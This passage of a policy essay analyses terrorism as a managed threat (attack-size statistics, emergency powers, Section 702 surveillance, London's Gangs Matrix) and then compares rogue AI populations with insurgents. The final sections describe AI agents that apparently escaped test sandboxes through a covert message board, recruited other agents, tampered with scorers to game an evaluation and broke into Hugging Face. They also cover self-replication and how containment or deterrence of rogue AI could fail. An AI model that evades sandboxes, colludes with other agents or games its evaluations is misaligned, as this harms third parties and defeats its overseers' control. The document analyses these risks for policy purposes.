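| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 150 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 15 a year |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | about one every three years |
| Nuclear bomb in New York | $5 trillion | about one every 67 years |

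They find the first three figures implausible. The FBI's counterterrorism work does much better. It cost about $3 billion a year, and it pays for itself if it removes 90% of the risk and an attack like 11 September would otherwise occur once every 60 years. Hardened cockpit doors also look worth the money, while body scanners and air marshals cost nearly as much as the FBI's work and seem to add little.

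Critics reply that terrorism kills few people because the spending works. Mueller and Stewart examined 124 Islamist plots against targets in the United States between 2001 and 2017. The authorities stopped 97 of them, most of which were planned by people with little skill or organisation. Mueller and Stewart think a few of these plotters might have managed an attack if left alone, which could have raised deaths from about six a year to 12 or perhaps 18. The estimate covers only the plots that came to light, but they ask why, if cleverer plotters were hiding, none had acted in more than a decade. That is a fair question about the United States, although a patient group may not be ready yet. The Cato Institute (2022), which published one of their papers, still complained that the government had kept the spending in place.

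### Rare, very large attacks

An annual average may not resemble any actual year. Terrorists killed 3,463 people in the United States between 1970 and 2016, an average of 74 a year, but 86% of the deaths came in 2001. The average for the other years was about ten.

Suppose that three threats each kill an average of 30 people a year in a country of 330 million.

| Threat | Deaths when it strikes | How often it strikes | Average deaths a year | Chance of 20 years without a strike |
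|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | every year | 30 | 0% |
| B | 3,000 | once a century | 30 | 82% |
| C | 3 million | once in 100,000 years | 30 | over 99.9% |

Threats A, B and C each give a resident a 1 in 11 million chance of dying in any year, far below the level at which regulators act. The country could absorb Threat A indefinitely, and it would survive Threat B, with political consequences. Threat C could destroy it as a functioning state. Twenty years of records would probably show no deaths from B or C, so a government relying on experience could not tell either from a harmless group.

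Regulators' thresholds for acceptable risk fail for attacks on the scale of 11 September. In a country of 330 million, an annual risk of death of 1 in 700,000 means about 470 deaths a year. An attack as deadly as 11 September every seven years would average fewer deaths than that and so count as acceptable, though almost nobody would agree. Mueller and Stewart's cost calculation gives a more sensible answer, because at $200 billion an attack the losses would be nearly $29 billion a year.

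Researchers judge how likely such attacks are by studying the distribution of attack sizes. Most attacks kill few people and a very small number kill hundreds or thousands, so their sizes do not cluster around an average as adults' heights do. The simplest description of this pattern is a power law, in which the frequency of attacks of size x is proportional to x^−α, and a smaller exponent α means more very large attacks. If α is 2.4, then among attacks that kill at least ten people, about 1 in 25 kills at least 100 and about 1 in 630 kills at least 1,000. The chance falls about 25-fold with each tenfold increase in size, but it never drops suddenly to zero.

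Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, fitted such curves to 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. They left out the 11 September attack on New York, so that it would not affect the estimate of its own likelihood, and resampled the remaining data thousands of times to measure the uncertainty. With α at about 2.4, any one deadly attack has about a 1 in 37,000 chance of killing at least 2,749 people, the New York toll. Over 13,274 attacks, that gives a 30% chance of at least one that large. Two other curves that fit the data about as well gave 19% and 11%, while a looser version of the power law gave 35%. Clauset and Woodard put the chance at 11–35% and concluded that the size of the New York attack was not a statistical fluke.

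They also forecast the chance of another such attack somewhere in the world between 2012 and 2021. It was 4–12% if deadly attacks fell to about 400 a year, 19–46% if they continued at about 2,000, and 64–94% if they rose to 10,000. Reducing the number of ordinary attacks would therefore reduce the chance of a catastrophic one, which is an argument for suppression.

No attack of that size happened in the decade. The middle forecast had given a 54–81% chance of no such attack, so its absence is only weak evidence against the method. But deadly attacks exceeded 2,000 a year when the Islamic State was at its height, which counts somewhat against the higher estimates.

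We can check Mueller and Stewart's sums against the forecasts. Even the highest forecast, 94% in ten years, implies only one such attack about every three and a half years worldwide, whereas the extra $75 billion would have to prevent at least one every three years in the United States alone. The spending still looks excessive if the worst attack is the size of 11 September, but a power law sets no upper limit on size. With α at 2.4, attacks that kill at least 2,749 people would kill 3.5 times that number on average. If losses rose in proportion to deaths, preventing one of these attacks every nine years would justify the spending.

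The answer is very sensitive to the exponent. Clauset and Woodard estimated α at 1.93 for international attacks, where attacker and target come from different countries. A power law with an exponent below 2 has no finite average, because larger events add more to the total than their rarity takes away. The true average is finite, since an attack cannot kill more people than exist. But it depends almost entirely on the size of the largest possible attack, which past attacks cannot establish.

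The statistician Gentry White objected to predicting rare events from history alone (*Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, 2013). Clauset and Woodard replied in their *Rejoinder* (2014) that the sizes of attacks worldwide follow such a regular pattern that small attacks may give accurate estimates for large ones. That is reasonable while attackers use similar weapons, but it gives little guidance about a new weapon. Clauset and Woodard themselves warn that their method assumes stable conditions over the long run.

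Mueller and Stewart called 11 September an aberration because no other attack had done even a tenth as much damage. The attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people, has weakened that argument. Their case against some of the alarm about nuclear terrorism is stronger. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city, by terrorist or other means, at 20% a year. At that rate there was only a 9% chance of no explosion in the following 11 years, so the fact that none happened is good evidence that he was wrong. It doesn't rule out a chance of 0.5% a year, which would produce 11 years without an explosion 95% of the time. If an explosion caused a loss of $5 trillion, even that risk would cost an average of $25 billion a year. For people worried about this risk, Mueller and Stewart recommend securing nuclear material, which is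 a better answer than general security spending.

### What the public will bear

Polling on public fear is more reassuring than political debate suggests. Since 2002 about a quarter of Americans have said that the 2001 attacks permanently changed how they live. Yet the share of Americans satisfied with their own physical safety was 88% before the attacks and rose slightly afterwards. The share naming terrorism as the country's most important problem jumped after the London bombings and the rise of the Islamic State, but it has never passed 20% since 2002.

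Behaviour changed less after the September 11 attacks than people said it had. Cinema attendance in the United States rose from 1.42 billion in 2000 to 1.64 billion in 2002, and domestic leisure trips also rose. But air travel took more than three years to recover fully, and hundreds of people died on the roads because they drove instead of flying. After smaller attacks the effects faded quickly. Hotels in Orlando were slightly fuller in early 2017 than a year earlier, although a gunman had killed 49 people at a nightclub there in June 2016.

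Mueller and Stewart, who have long argued that people overreact to terrorism, collected most of this evidence, and cinema tickets are a crude measure of fear. But a 1978 survey also suggests that people may become used to persistent, low-level violence. About 60% of Americans and 30% of Britons called terrorism a very serious threat, in a year when it killed 88 people in the United Kingdom and nobody in the United States.

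People may also tolerate attacks because the victims are somebody else. After the Good Friday Agreement, political killings in Northern Ireland mostly took place in poor neighbourhoods and drew little attention. In 1985 a bomb destroyed an Air India flight from Canada, killing 329 people, 280 of them Canadians. Relative to population, Canada lost about as many people as the United States did in the September 11 attacks, but it did not start a war. Mueller and Stewart cite this as admirable restraint. But most of the victims were of Indian descent, and many Canadians at the time saw the bombing as a foreign tragedy.

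After the largest attacks, public opinion can turn quickly towards war. Bush's approval rating rose from about 50% to 90% within two weeks of 11 September, and most Americans backed the invasion of Afghanistan. Israelis had put up with rocket fire for years before the attack of October 2023 ended their tolerance of Hamas's rule in Gaza. The public half of the sixth premise therefore depends on the fourth, because people will probably keep tolerating small attacks, but one very large attack can end their patience.

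### Why leaders promise defeat

The journalist James Fallows, whom Mueller and Stewart quote, explains why politicians have an incentive to back more security. Nobody can prove them wrong, since they can say after a quiet year that it worked and after an attack that the country needs more. A politician who wants to spend less can never prove he was right, and voters will blame him for the next attack.

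Leaders may overestimate the political risk of speaking plainly. In 2007 Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, told people to "get a life" and said they were more likely to be struck by lightning than by terrorism. He won re-election two years later. American airports let passengers carry short scissors again from 2005, with little protest. Relative to their size, Britain, Canada and Australia spent less than half as much on homeland security as the United States, and their politicians did not appear to suffer for it. But an attempt to allow small knives back on American planes failed in 2013.

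Cowardice is one reason governments promise to defeat an armed group, but they also have strategic reasons. If a government admits it cannot win, the group has more reason to hold out and potential recruits have less reason to fear joining. Soldiers and allied governments also find it harder to accept losses for a stalemate. In Northern Ireland, the IRA heard Maudling's admission at the same time as the public.

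Promising defeat has drawbacks, however. Each successful attack looks like a broken promise, which increases the pressure for a dramatic response, and Mueller and Stewart count overreaction among the largest costs of terrorism. The promise also encourages governments to extend emergency powers, because they can describe those powers as temporary until victory. And a government that promises defeat has no reason to state how much harm it expects in the meantime. Maudling would not give a figure for his acceptable level, and his successors have been just as reluctant. After an attack, voters therefore cannot tell whether the policy has failed or whether its planners had expected about that much harm.

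## Surveillance and civil liberties under permanent threat management

Governments usually ask for emergency powers on a temporary basis. People give up some protection from the state, such as the right to see a judge soon after arrest, and are supposed to get it back when the emergency ends. When a government only manages a threat, the emergency never ends. El Salvador's state of exception, which its legislature keeps extending, is an extreme case, but older democracies have also turned temporary powers into lasting ones.

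As counterterrorism succeeds and plotters become rarer, screening also flags more innocent people for each plotter it finds. Suppose a government screens 60 million people with a tool that flags 99% of terrorist plotters and 0.1% of everyone else. If there are 1,000 plotters, the tool flags 990 of them and about 60,000 innocent people, so one in 62 people flagged is a plotter. If arrests cut the number of plotters to 100, the tool flags 99 of them and still flags about 60,000 innocent people, so only one in 607 is a plotter.

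### Temporary powers that stayed

In November 1974, IRA bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which was to last six months. Police could hold a suspect for up to seven days with a minister's approval rather than a judge's. Ministers could also ban people from Great Britain, including British citizens from Northern Ireland. According to the sociologist Paddy Hillyard, police in Great Britain had detained about 7,000 people in connection with Northern Ireland by the end of 1991 and had released 86% of them without taking any action.

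Parliament kept renewing the powers and replaced the act three times, each time keeping "Temporary Provisions" in the title. The Terrorism Act 2000 then put most of them into permanent law. The IRA was on ceasefire by then and the Good Friday Agreement was two years old, but ministers argued that the country also needed protection from foreign and other domestic groups.

France declared a state of emergency on the night of the Paris attacks in November 2015. Officials could order house searches and confine people to their home towns without a judge's approval. In the first three months, more than 3,000 searches led to only a handful of terrorism investigations. Officials also confined about two dozen climate activists during the Paris climate conference. On 14 July 2016 President François Hollande said the emergency would end that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice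 and killed 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency again. It ended in November 2017, after parliament had written milder versions of its main powers into ordinary law. Parliament made these powers permanent in 2021.

Three days after the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress authorised force against those responsible and anyone who had harboured them, without setting an end date. Presidents have since relied on this authorisation in around 20 countries and against the Islamic State, which did not exist in 2001 and later fought al-Qaeda. It is also the legal basis for detention at Guantánamo Bay. The Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that the government could hold enemy fighters until the end of hostilities, which could mean for life if the war never ends. Congress repealed its two authorisations for war with Iraq in December 2025 but left the 2001 one in force.

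### The bulk collection of phone records

After the September 2001 attacks, the National Security Agency (NSA) secretly began collecting records of nearly all calls handled by certain American phone companies. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what people said. President Bush renewed his approval every 30 to 45 days. From 2006 approval came instead from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and normally hears only the government's side.

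An analyst could start a search only from a number that a senior official had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. The search could then extend to that number's contacts, their contacts, and one step further. If every phone had 50 contacts and none overlapped, one search would reach 127,550 numbers (50 + 2,500 + 125,000).

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in June 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US agency whose members can read classified files, examined it and reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Over seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. A majority of the board also judged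 the programme unlawful.

Frequent renewal had not exposed this. The court repeatedly approved the programme for seven years before one of its judges wrote an opinion explaining why it was legal, and that opinion came after the leak.

Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in 2015, when the law behind it was due to expire. Under the replacement programme, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request those of a suspect's contacts. The NSA still collected 151 million records in 2016 and 534 million in 2017, counting duplicates, according to the Cato Institute, a critic of the programme. The NSA shut down the replacement in 2019, and Congress let the legal authority lapse the next year. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the replacement had cost about $100 million and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have.

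### Section 702

The case for Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, is much stronger. The law lets the government order American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each person. Once a year the surveillance court reviews the kinds of intelligence sought and the agencies' rules for choosing targets, storing messages and searching them.

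The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that the government had 349,823 targets in 2025, 30% more than in 2023. The programme covered foreign governments, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction until 2025, when the court also allowed it to cover drug trafficking. The judges first refused because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not spell out a strict enough standard for information about Americans, then approved a corrected version two months later.

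When a target writes to an American, the American's messages enter the database too, and the FBI can search for them without a warrant.

| Year | FBI searches for Americans' information |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The figures to 2023 come from The Record, and the later ones from ODNI. Between 2020 and early 2022, FBI staff made more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*. They looked up Black Lives Matter protesters, people involved in the attack on the US Capitol, journalists and crime victims. They also searched for 19,000 donors to a single congressional campaign, according to *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* in the newsletter Locke Step. The court called the violations "persistent and widespread".

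In 2024 Congress required prior approval and a written justification for these searches. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, points out that the same law greatly widened the range of companies the government can compel to help. The Justice Department's inspector general found that 98.6% of the FBI's searches complied with the rules in the year to April 2025. But he also found the FBI's auditing office understaffed and would not say the problems were entirely over, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

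A secret ruling in March 2026 makes the compliance rate less reassuring. The court reportedly objected to filters that let analysts pick out an American's messages without the required approval and records. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that such searches were missing from both the audits and the annual count. If so, the 98.6% rate covers only the searches the FBI logged, and the table may overstate the fall. The law required the government to publish the ruling or a summary by 13 September, but neither had appeared by late October.

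### What Section 702 has achieved

The oversight board's 2014 report on Section 702 counted about 30 cases in which the programme had first alerted investigators to unknown terrorists or plots. Agents found Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009, after the NSA intercepted his email to an al-Qaeda contact in Pakistan. In 2025, 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence brief used information from the programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *Expiring Spy Law Has Key Role in Trump's Daily Brief, Board Says* (2026). That figure shows how much officials use the information but not how much harm they prevented with it.

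The evidence for searching Americans' messages is weaker. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a majority of the board concluded in 2023 that Section 702 made the United States safer, but that the government had not shown these searches to be comparably valuable. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, quotes the board as saying that the government could not identify one criminal prosecution that arose from them. The FBI also uses the searches for purposes other than prosecution, including warning people whom foreign spies or hackers have targeted.

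Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that the board's staff defended the searches in an April 2026 report, saying they had helped diplomats negotiate the release of hostages and warning that the FBI's hesitation to run them could let threats go unnoticed. But the Record reports that only about 28% of the searches in 2025 returned any Section 702 information, down from 38% in 2024. Based on the totals in the table, roughly 2,100 searches returned information in each year, so the extra searches in 2025 seem to have found almost nothing more.

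### After the expiry date

The 2024 law set Section 702 to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress moved the date to 12 June, and the House then rejected another short extension by 218 votes to 198. Democrats objected to the acting director of national intelligence, and 19 Republicans voted against a bill without a warrant requirement, according to Locke Step.

Surveillance continued after Section 702 lapsed. Court orders already in force remain valid until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, and the March 2026 order runs until 17 March 2027. In November the new director, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had caused no substantial drop in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted a quick renewal, in case companies began to refuse orders.

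Without a renewal, agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent, which would make the programme far smaller. Supporters want to add an extension to the annual defence bill, but the outcome was still unsettled on 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). More than two dozen advocacy groups oppose the plan because Congress might never hold a separate vote on warrants.

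### London's Gangs Matrix

Police forces that concentrate on a small number of violent people, as Boston's did, need a list of them. London's Metropolitan Police created one, the Gangs Matrix, after the riots of 2011. Officers used convictions and intelligence to score each person's risk of violence, and shared the names with councils and other agencies. In October 2017 it listed 3,806 people, some as young as 12. Amnesty International reported in 2018 that 78% were black, although black people made up about 13% of London's population and, by the police's own figures, committed 27% of serious youth violence.

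The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled in November 2018 that the matrix had seriously breached data protection law. The matrix didn't clearly separate victims of gang crime from offenders. Some boroughs kept informal lists of people whom police had already removed, and officers shared personal details too widely. In 2017 a council in east London emailed an unredacted list of 203 people to 44 recipients, and rival gang members later obtained copies. The regulator fined the council £145,000 but could not establish whether the leak had caused any of the violence that followed.

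A review by the mayor's office found that 38% of the people listed posed little or no risk. It also found that people offended less after police added them to the list, which supports the police's case for keeping one. But, as with focused deterrence, some of that drop in offending would probably have happened anyway. Police removed more than 1,000 names, and in 2022, facing a legal challenge, they accepted that the matrix had been unlawful. They replaced it in 2024 with a new system for ranking violent offenders.

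The burdens of managing a threat often fall on minorities, such as young black Londoners and, earlier, Irish people in Britain. This makes the policy easier to sustain, because the majority is protected and seldom bears those burdens. The targets of Section 702 surveillance have even less influence, since they are foreigners abroad who cannot vote in American elections. A warrant requirement would protect Americans' messages but not theirs.

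### The defenders' case

Defenders of these powers point first to prevented attacks. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in October 2024 that MI5 and the police had stopped 43 late-stage plots since March 2017. Outsiders cannot check how many would have succeeded or which powers were essential, but court convictions show that some of the plots were serious.

Their second argument is that permanent laws can be milder than temporary ones. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 moved the power to extend detention from ministers to judges and dropped the earlier bans on entering Great Britain. France's 2017 law requires a judge's approval for house searches. A parliament writing ordinary law has time to add such protections, whereas Britain's MPs had only days to pass the temporary law of 1974.

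Their third argument is that surveillance is much less violent than war. In the RAND count, policing ended far more terrorist groups than military force did, and police need information to make arrests. Even a large, intrusive database does less harm than an air campaign that kills thousands of people. A government that monitored computing power to find rogue AI systems could make the same argument.

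These are good reasons to keep some surveillance, but each has limits. Surveillance doesn't always replace force, because intelligence agencies also use intercepted messages to choose targets for air strikes. Judicial oversight protects people best when a judge examines the evidence against one person, but under Section 702 the court approves rules that cover hundreds of thousands of people.

### Do the safeguards work?

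Legislators have tried to limit these powers with expiry dates, regular renewal votes and independent reviewers.

| Power | First time limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's 1974 act | Six months | Renewed or replaced until the permanent act took over in 2001 |
| France's state of emergency | 12 days | Extended six times, then partly written into permanent law |
| US authority used for phone records | End of 2005 | Renewed, narrowed in 2015, lapsed in 2020 |
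| Britain's 28-day detention limit | One year | Lapsed in January 2011 |
| Section 702 | End of 2012 | Renewed three times, lapsed in June 2026 with collection continuing |

Expiry dates gave legislators a chance to change the law, but legislators rarely used it to end a power the security services valued. Britain's 28-day limit on detention without charge lapsed after police had gone more than three years without holding anyone beyond 14 days. The NSA had already given up its phone records programme when the programme's legal authority expired. The lapse of Section 702 could become the first exception if Congress lets the March 2027 date pass.

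Independent reviewers can find out what the public and most legislators cannot, but they depend on others to act. Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who has access to secret material, criticised police for years for overusing a power to stop and search people without suspicion. Police used the power more than 100,000 times in 2009–10 without making an arrest for terrorism, and continued to use it until the European Court of Human Rights ruled against it in 2010.

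Reviewers are also easy to remove. President Trump forced out the US oversight board's three Democratic members in 2025. According to the Cato Institute, a federal court ruled the removals unlawful, but the government appealed. The board needs three members to open an investigation or issue a formal report, and it had only one when its staff defended Section 702 in April 2026.

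## How rogue AI populations differ from militant groups

No public report describes AI systems spreading outside anyone's control, but today's models have some of the abilities a rogue AI population would need. In laboratory tests, Air, Volkov and colleagues found that some models broke into deliberately vulnerable computers and set up working copies of themselves there (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). To last, a population would also have to obtain money and computing power and survive attempts to eliminate it.

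Writers on AI safety have compared rogue AI systems with insurgents. In a 2024 discussion of the post *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication* on the forum LessWrong, Hjalmar Wijk argued that it might be hard to shut down every rogue AI operation, just as governments have found it very hard to eliminate insurgencies and hacker networks completely (the comment is listed in *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*). Wijk, who models threats for METR, a research group that tests AI systems, also thought that the world could limit the scale of these operations and keep them from getting most of the supply of advanced chips. Rogue AI would then be a managed threat. Another participant replied that rogue systems would become easier to find the more work they did, and that it would be fairly easy to stop them from paying for chips.

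Insurgencies last because of particular traits, and a rogue AI population would share only some of them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model with tools that let it run commands and work on a task for hours. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret code as proof. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet and away from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake.

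*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents stuck on impossible tasks found a way to leave notes for one another through a service that supplied them with software. About 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were mainly looking for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could get a passing score on tasks they could not do. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

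According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the server workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. The company noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and began containing it the next day. By then the attack had been fading for a week, because many of the agents' runs had ended on 12 July.

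The Princeton economist Chassang (2026) points out in *Interactive Alignment* that the published reports do not suggest that any agent made a full copy of itself. He thinks ideas spread between agents instead, much as habits spread between people. The evidence has gaps, though. The independent investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could also redact their report, although the investigators say they disclosed every redaction that was important to their conclusions.

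One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot. The agents' coordination seems to justify that description. They also added members, as a rogue population must, by persuading agents already launched by OpenAI to join them. But they ran on OpenAI's computers, and the attack faded when their runs stopped.

### Copying and the speed of regrowth

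A militant group has to persuade, vet and train its recruits. Suppression relies on this being slow, as do programmes that try to cut a cartel's recruitment. To increase its numbers, a rogue AI system would only need a computer able to run a copy, and the copy would start with all the original's skills.

Unlike an air strike, deleting a copy of an AI agent leaves no angry relatives to join the group. But AI agents can also recruit. On the message board, a coordinating agent appointed "recruiters", and more than 90% of the 533 agents active there during the attack on Hugging Face joined in. A rogue population could therefore recruit agents that other people are running for ordinary work.

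The worst difference for the defender is how fast a rogue AI population could regrow. Suppose an operation cuts a group from 1,000 members to 10, and the group then grows without reaching its ceiling. At 30% a year, the rate in the earlier examples, it would take ln(100)/0.3, or about 15 years, to return to 1,000. If it doubled every week, it would take log₂(100), or about 6.6 weeks.

| Growth | Time to return from 10 to 1,000 | Share the defender must remove to keep numbers level |
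|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 15 years | 26% each year |
| Doubles every month | 6.6 months | 50% each month |
| Doubles every week | 6.6 weeks | 50% each week |

A government that cut the slow group to 10 could turn to other things for a decade. Against the fast group, it would have to repeat a 99% cut every six or seven weeks. "Mowing the grass" depends on long quiet intervals, which the fast group's growth would not allow.

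Weekly doubling is an assumption, since nobody has measured how fast AI systems would spread against real opposition. It could not last long, because at that rate 1,000 systems would become a billion in 20 weeks, and they would run out of chips well before then. The danger is greatest in the early weeks, when there are few systems to find and the defender may not know they exist. OpenAI took 11 days to notice what its agents had begun on 8 July, and a population doubling weekly would nearly triple in that time.

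The incident also shows roughly how quickly agents can rebuild. After agents had set up a message board and broken into a service, OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July and blocked the routes they had used. It resumed its tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up a new board by a different method. Humans had been slower to act. Although a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

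### Losing experts and leaders

Decapitation and the pursuit of specialists rely on militant groups being slow to replace lost skills. An AI model's skills are in its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, so one surviving copy preserves all of the model's skills. Air and colleagues observe that anyone trying to contain such a system must disable every copy.

Even AI systems that are not copies of one another can share what they learn. Chassang compares this to plasmids, small rings of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance from one bacterium to another, sometimes across species. AI agents could similarly pass on know-how in files and prompts. The agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while an earlier board existed, so the idea may also have passed to them through training.

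Some knowledge is still easy to destroy because it is not in the weights. The Hugging Face agents kept their plans, passwords and division of labour on the message board. One coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. By the morning of 12 July, the runs of all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified had ended, and activity against Hugging Face dropped. The loss of coordinators cannot explain the whole drop, because many ordinary agents stopped at the same time and the attack had produced little of use. But the drop does suggest that cutting off communication could disrupt a group of AI agents even if removing experts did not.

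### Chips, shared flaws and neighbours

Members of a militant group need little more than food, some cash and somewhere to hide, which is partly why sanctions have done so little against al-Qaeda's branches. Rogue AIs would be more vulnerable to containment and sanctions, because a running model needs advanced chips, electricity and usually money to rent both. A rough 2024 estimate is that a large model might fill eight to twelve servers with eight data-centre chips each. One such installation could run many agents at once, so a defender who found it might quickly remove hundreds of members.

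Control over chips lowers the ceiling, K, in the regrowth equation, but not necessarily to zero, since large numbers of chips are already in private hands around the world and some countries might not cooperate. Wijk expected the position of rogue systems to worsen over time, as governments and companies took more care over who received newer chips. However, a stored model needs no chips and does not change over time, whereas militants who wait ten years grow older and lose touch with one another. Defeat would therefore be harder to confirm than it was in Sri Lanka, where the army could see that it held the Tigers' territory.

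The members of a militant group differ in skill, caution and loyalty, and police usually catch them one at a time. Copies of one model would share its flaws, so a method that detected or fooled one copy might work against thousands. Police did something similar to the Emotet malware when they used its own servers to remove it from victims' machines. Errors can also spread between agents. In the Hugging Face case, an early agent concluded that the scorer would read the record of each agent's work and disqualify any agent that had obtained its code improperly. Later agents accepted this, and hundreds of them spent days trying to get round a check that, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up.

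Similarity between copies also helps the attackers, because all of them can exploit a gap in the defences that one finds. Copies may also diverge, and selection could then make the population harder to catch, as it does in human groups. On the message board, some agents described their task differently after reading one another's notes, and at least one refused to take part because it considered the attack unethical.

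Insurgents hide among civilians, and counterinsurgency relies on civilians to report them. Some civilians support insurgents out of fear or kinship, and others out of anger at the government. A rogue AI population would lack these sources of support, although it could pay or deceive people. This favours the defender, but other AI agents may play the role that civilians play for insurgents. Chassang suggests training ordinary agents to recognise misbehaviour and report it to humans, which would spread detection through the whole population.

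He also simulated whether AI agents could police one another. A hundred AI farmers grow hops or barley and must trade with one another to brew beer. Each divides its beer between humans and the expansion of its farm, following a short list of written principles that it revises over time. Farms that invest more in expansion take over more of the farms that die, so generosity to humans is a disadvantage. Humans received beer for longer when farmers refused to trade with selfish partners. Farmers who enforced this rule strictly only while most others were sharing did best, sending humans 4,334 units of beer, against about 3,400 to 3,500 under stricter rules.

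Sharing still declined in every version. The simulation shows that some rules last longer than others, but it cannot show that real agents would report one another. The Hugging Face evidence is discouraging on that point, because most of the agents that came across the attack helped with it. They recognised that it was outside their task but tended to go along with their peers.

### Whether a rogue AI could be deterred

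Deterrence relies on fear of punishment, whether the threat comes from a nuclear power or from Boston's police. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, argue that it may have no hold on a powerful rogue AI. The three wrote the paper at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Their argument has three steps:

1. Deterrence needs an adversary that notices a threat, weighs the costs and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment.
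2. A highly capable AI outside human control is unlikely to have the incentives or ways of deciding that this assumes.
3. Once it can copy itself and secure its own computing power or energy, economic sanctions, the law and even military force may lose their effect.

A defender also has to know whom to threaten. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by AI agents. They wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought that if a rogue AI was responsible, the United States might find it nearly impossible to respond effectively, partly because the agents in the scenario had already spread widely.

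The second step is the weak point in the Los Alamos argument. Generous and colleagues describe the AI as "self-preserving", and a system that tries to preserve itself has something to lose. Any system with goals and foresight also needs itself or its copies to keep running to achieve those goals, so it should avoid actions that make a shutdown more likely. Chassang notes that AI agents, unlike bacteria, can reason about the future. But the agents in his own simulation do not plan around later punishment, so he treats bad principles as something that competition must weed out.

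The Hugging Face agents did respond to expected losses. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the secret codes that the test demanded, but they believed that using them would lead to disqualification. Some warned newcomers not to look at the codes. This imaginary penalty deterred them from the simplest way to cheat. Instead they turned to tampering with the scorer and their own records, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

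The penalty also stopped deterring agents that thought they were already disqualified. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but help the others. Threatening to delete one copy may be just as ineffective if that copy expects the rest to carry on. To deter a population like that, a government would have to threaten all of it or whatever it is trying to achieve.

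It would also have to treat quiet systems better than violent ones, as Lessing's work on cartels implies. Suppose a rogue AI values its survival at 100 and would gain 10 from an attack.

| Policy towards quiet systems | Chance of shutdown if quiet | Chance of shutdown after an attack | Extra expected loss from attacking | Does attacking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly leave them alone | 20% | 90% | 70 | No |
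| Hunt them all | 85% | 90% | 5 | Yes |

A government that hunts every rogue system as hard as it can gives each one little reason to hold back, but easing off gives them time to grow. A system might stay quiet because it expects to become stronger, and its quiet would look like successful deterrence, as Hamas's did. Deterrence would also fail if the system expected its attack to destroy the government's ability to respond. So deterrence might keep a weak rogue AI from small attacks, but it would be a poor reason to leave one running.

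### Grievances and bargains

Many militant groups have ended through politics. *The Challenges of Next-Gen Insurgency*, an article published by the US Army War College, describes how insurgents draw strength from grievances such as inequality, corruption and ethnic discrimination. A government can reduce support for insurgents by addressing these grievances, even without an agreement with their leaders.

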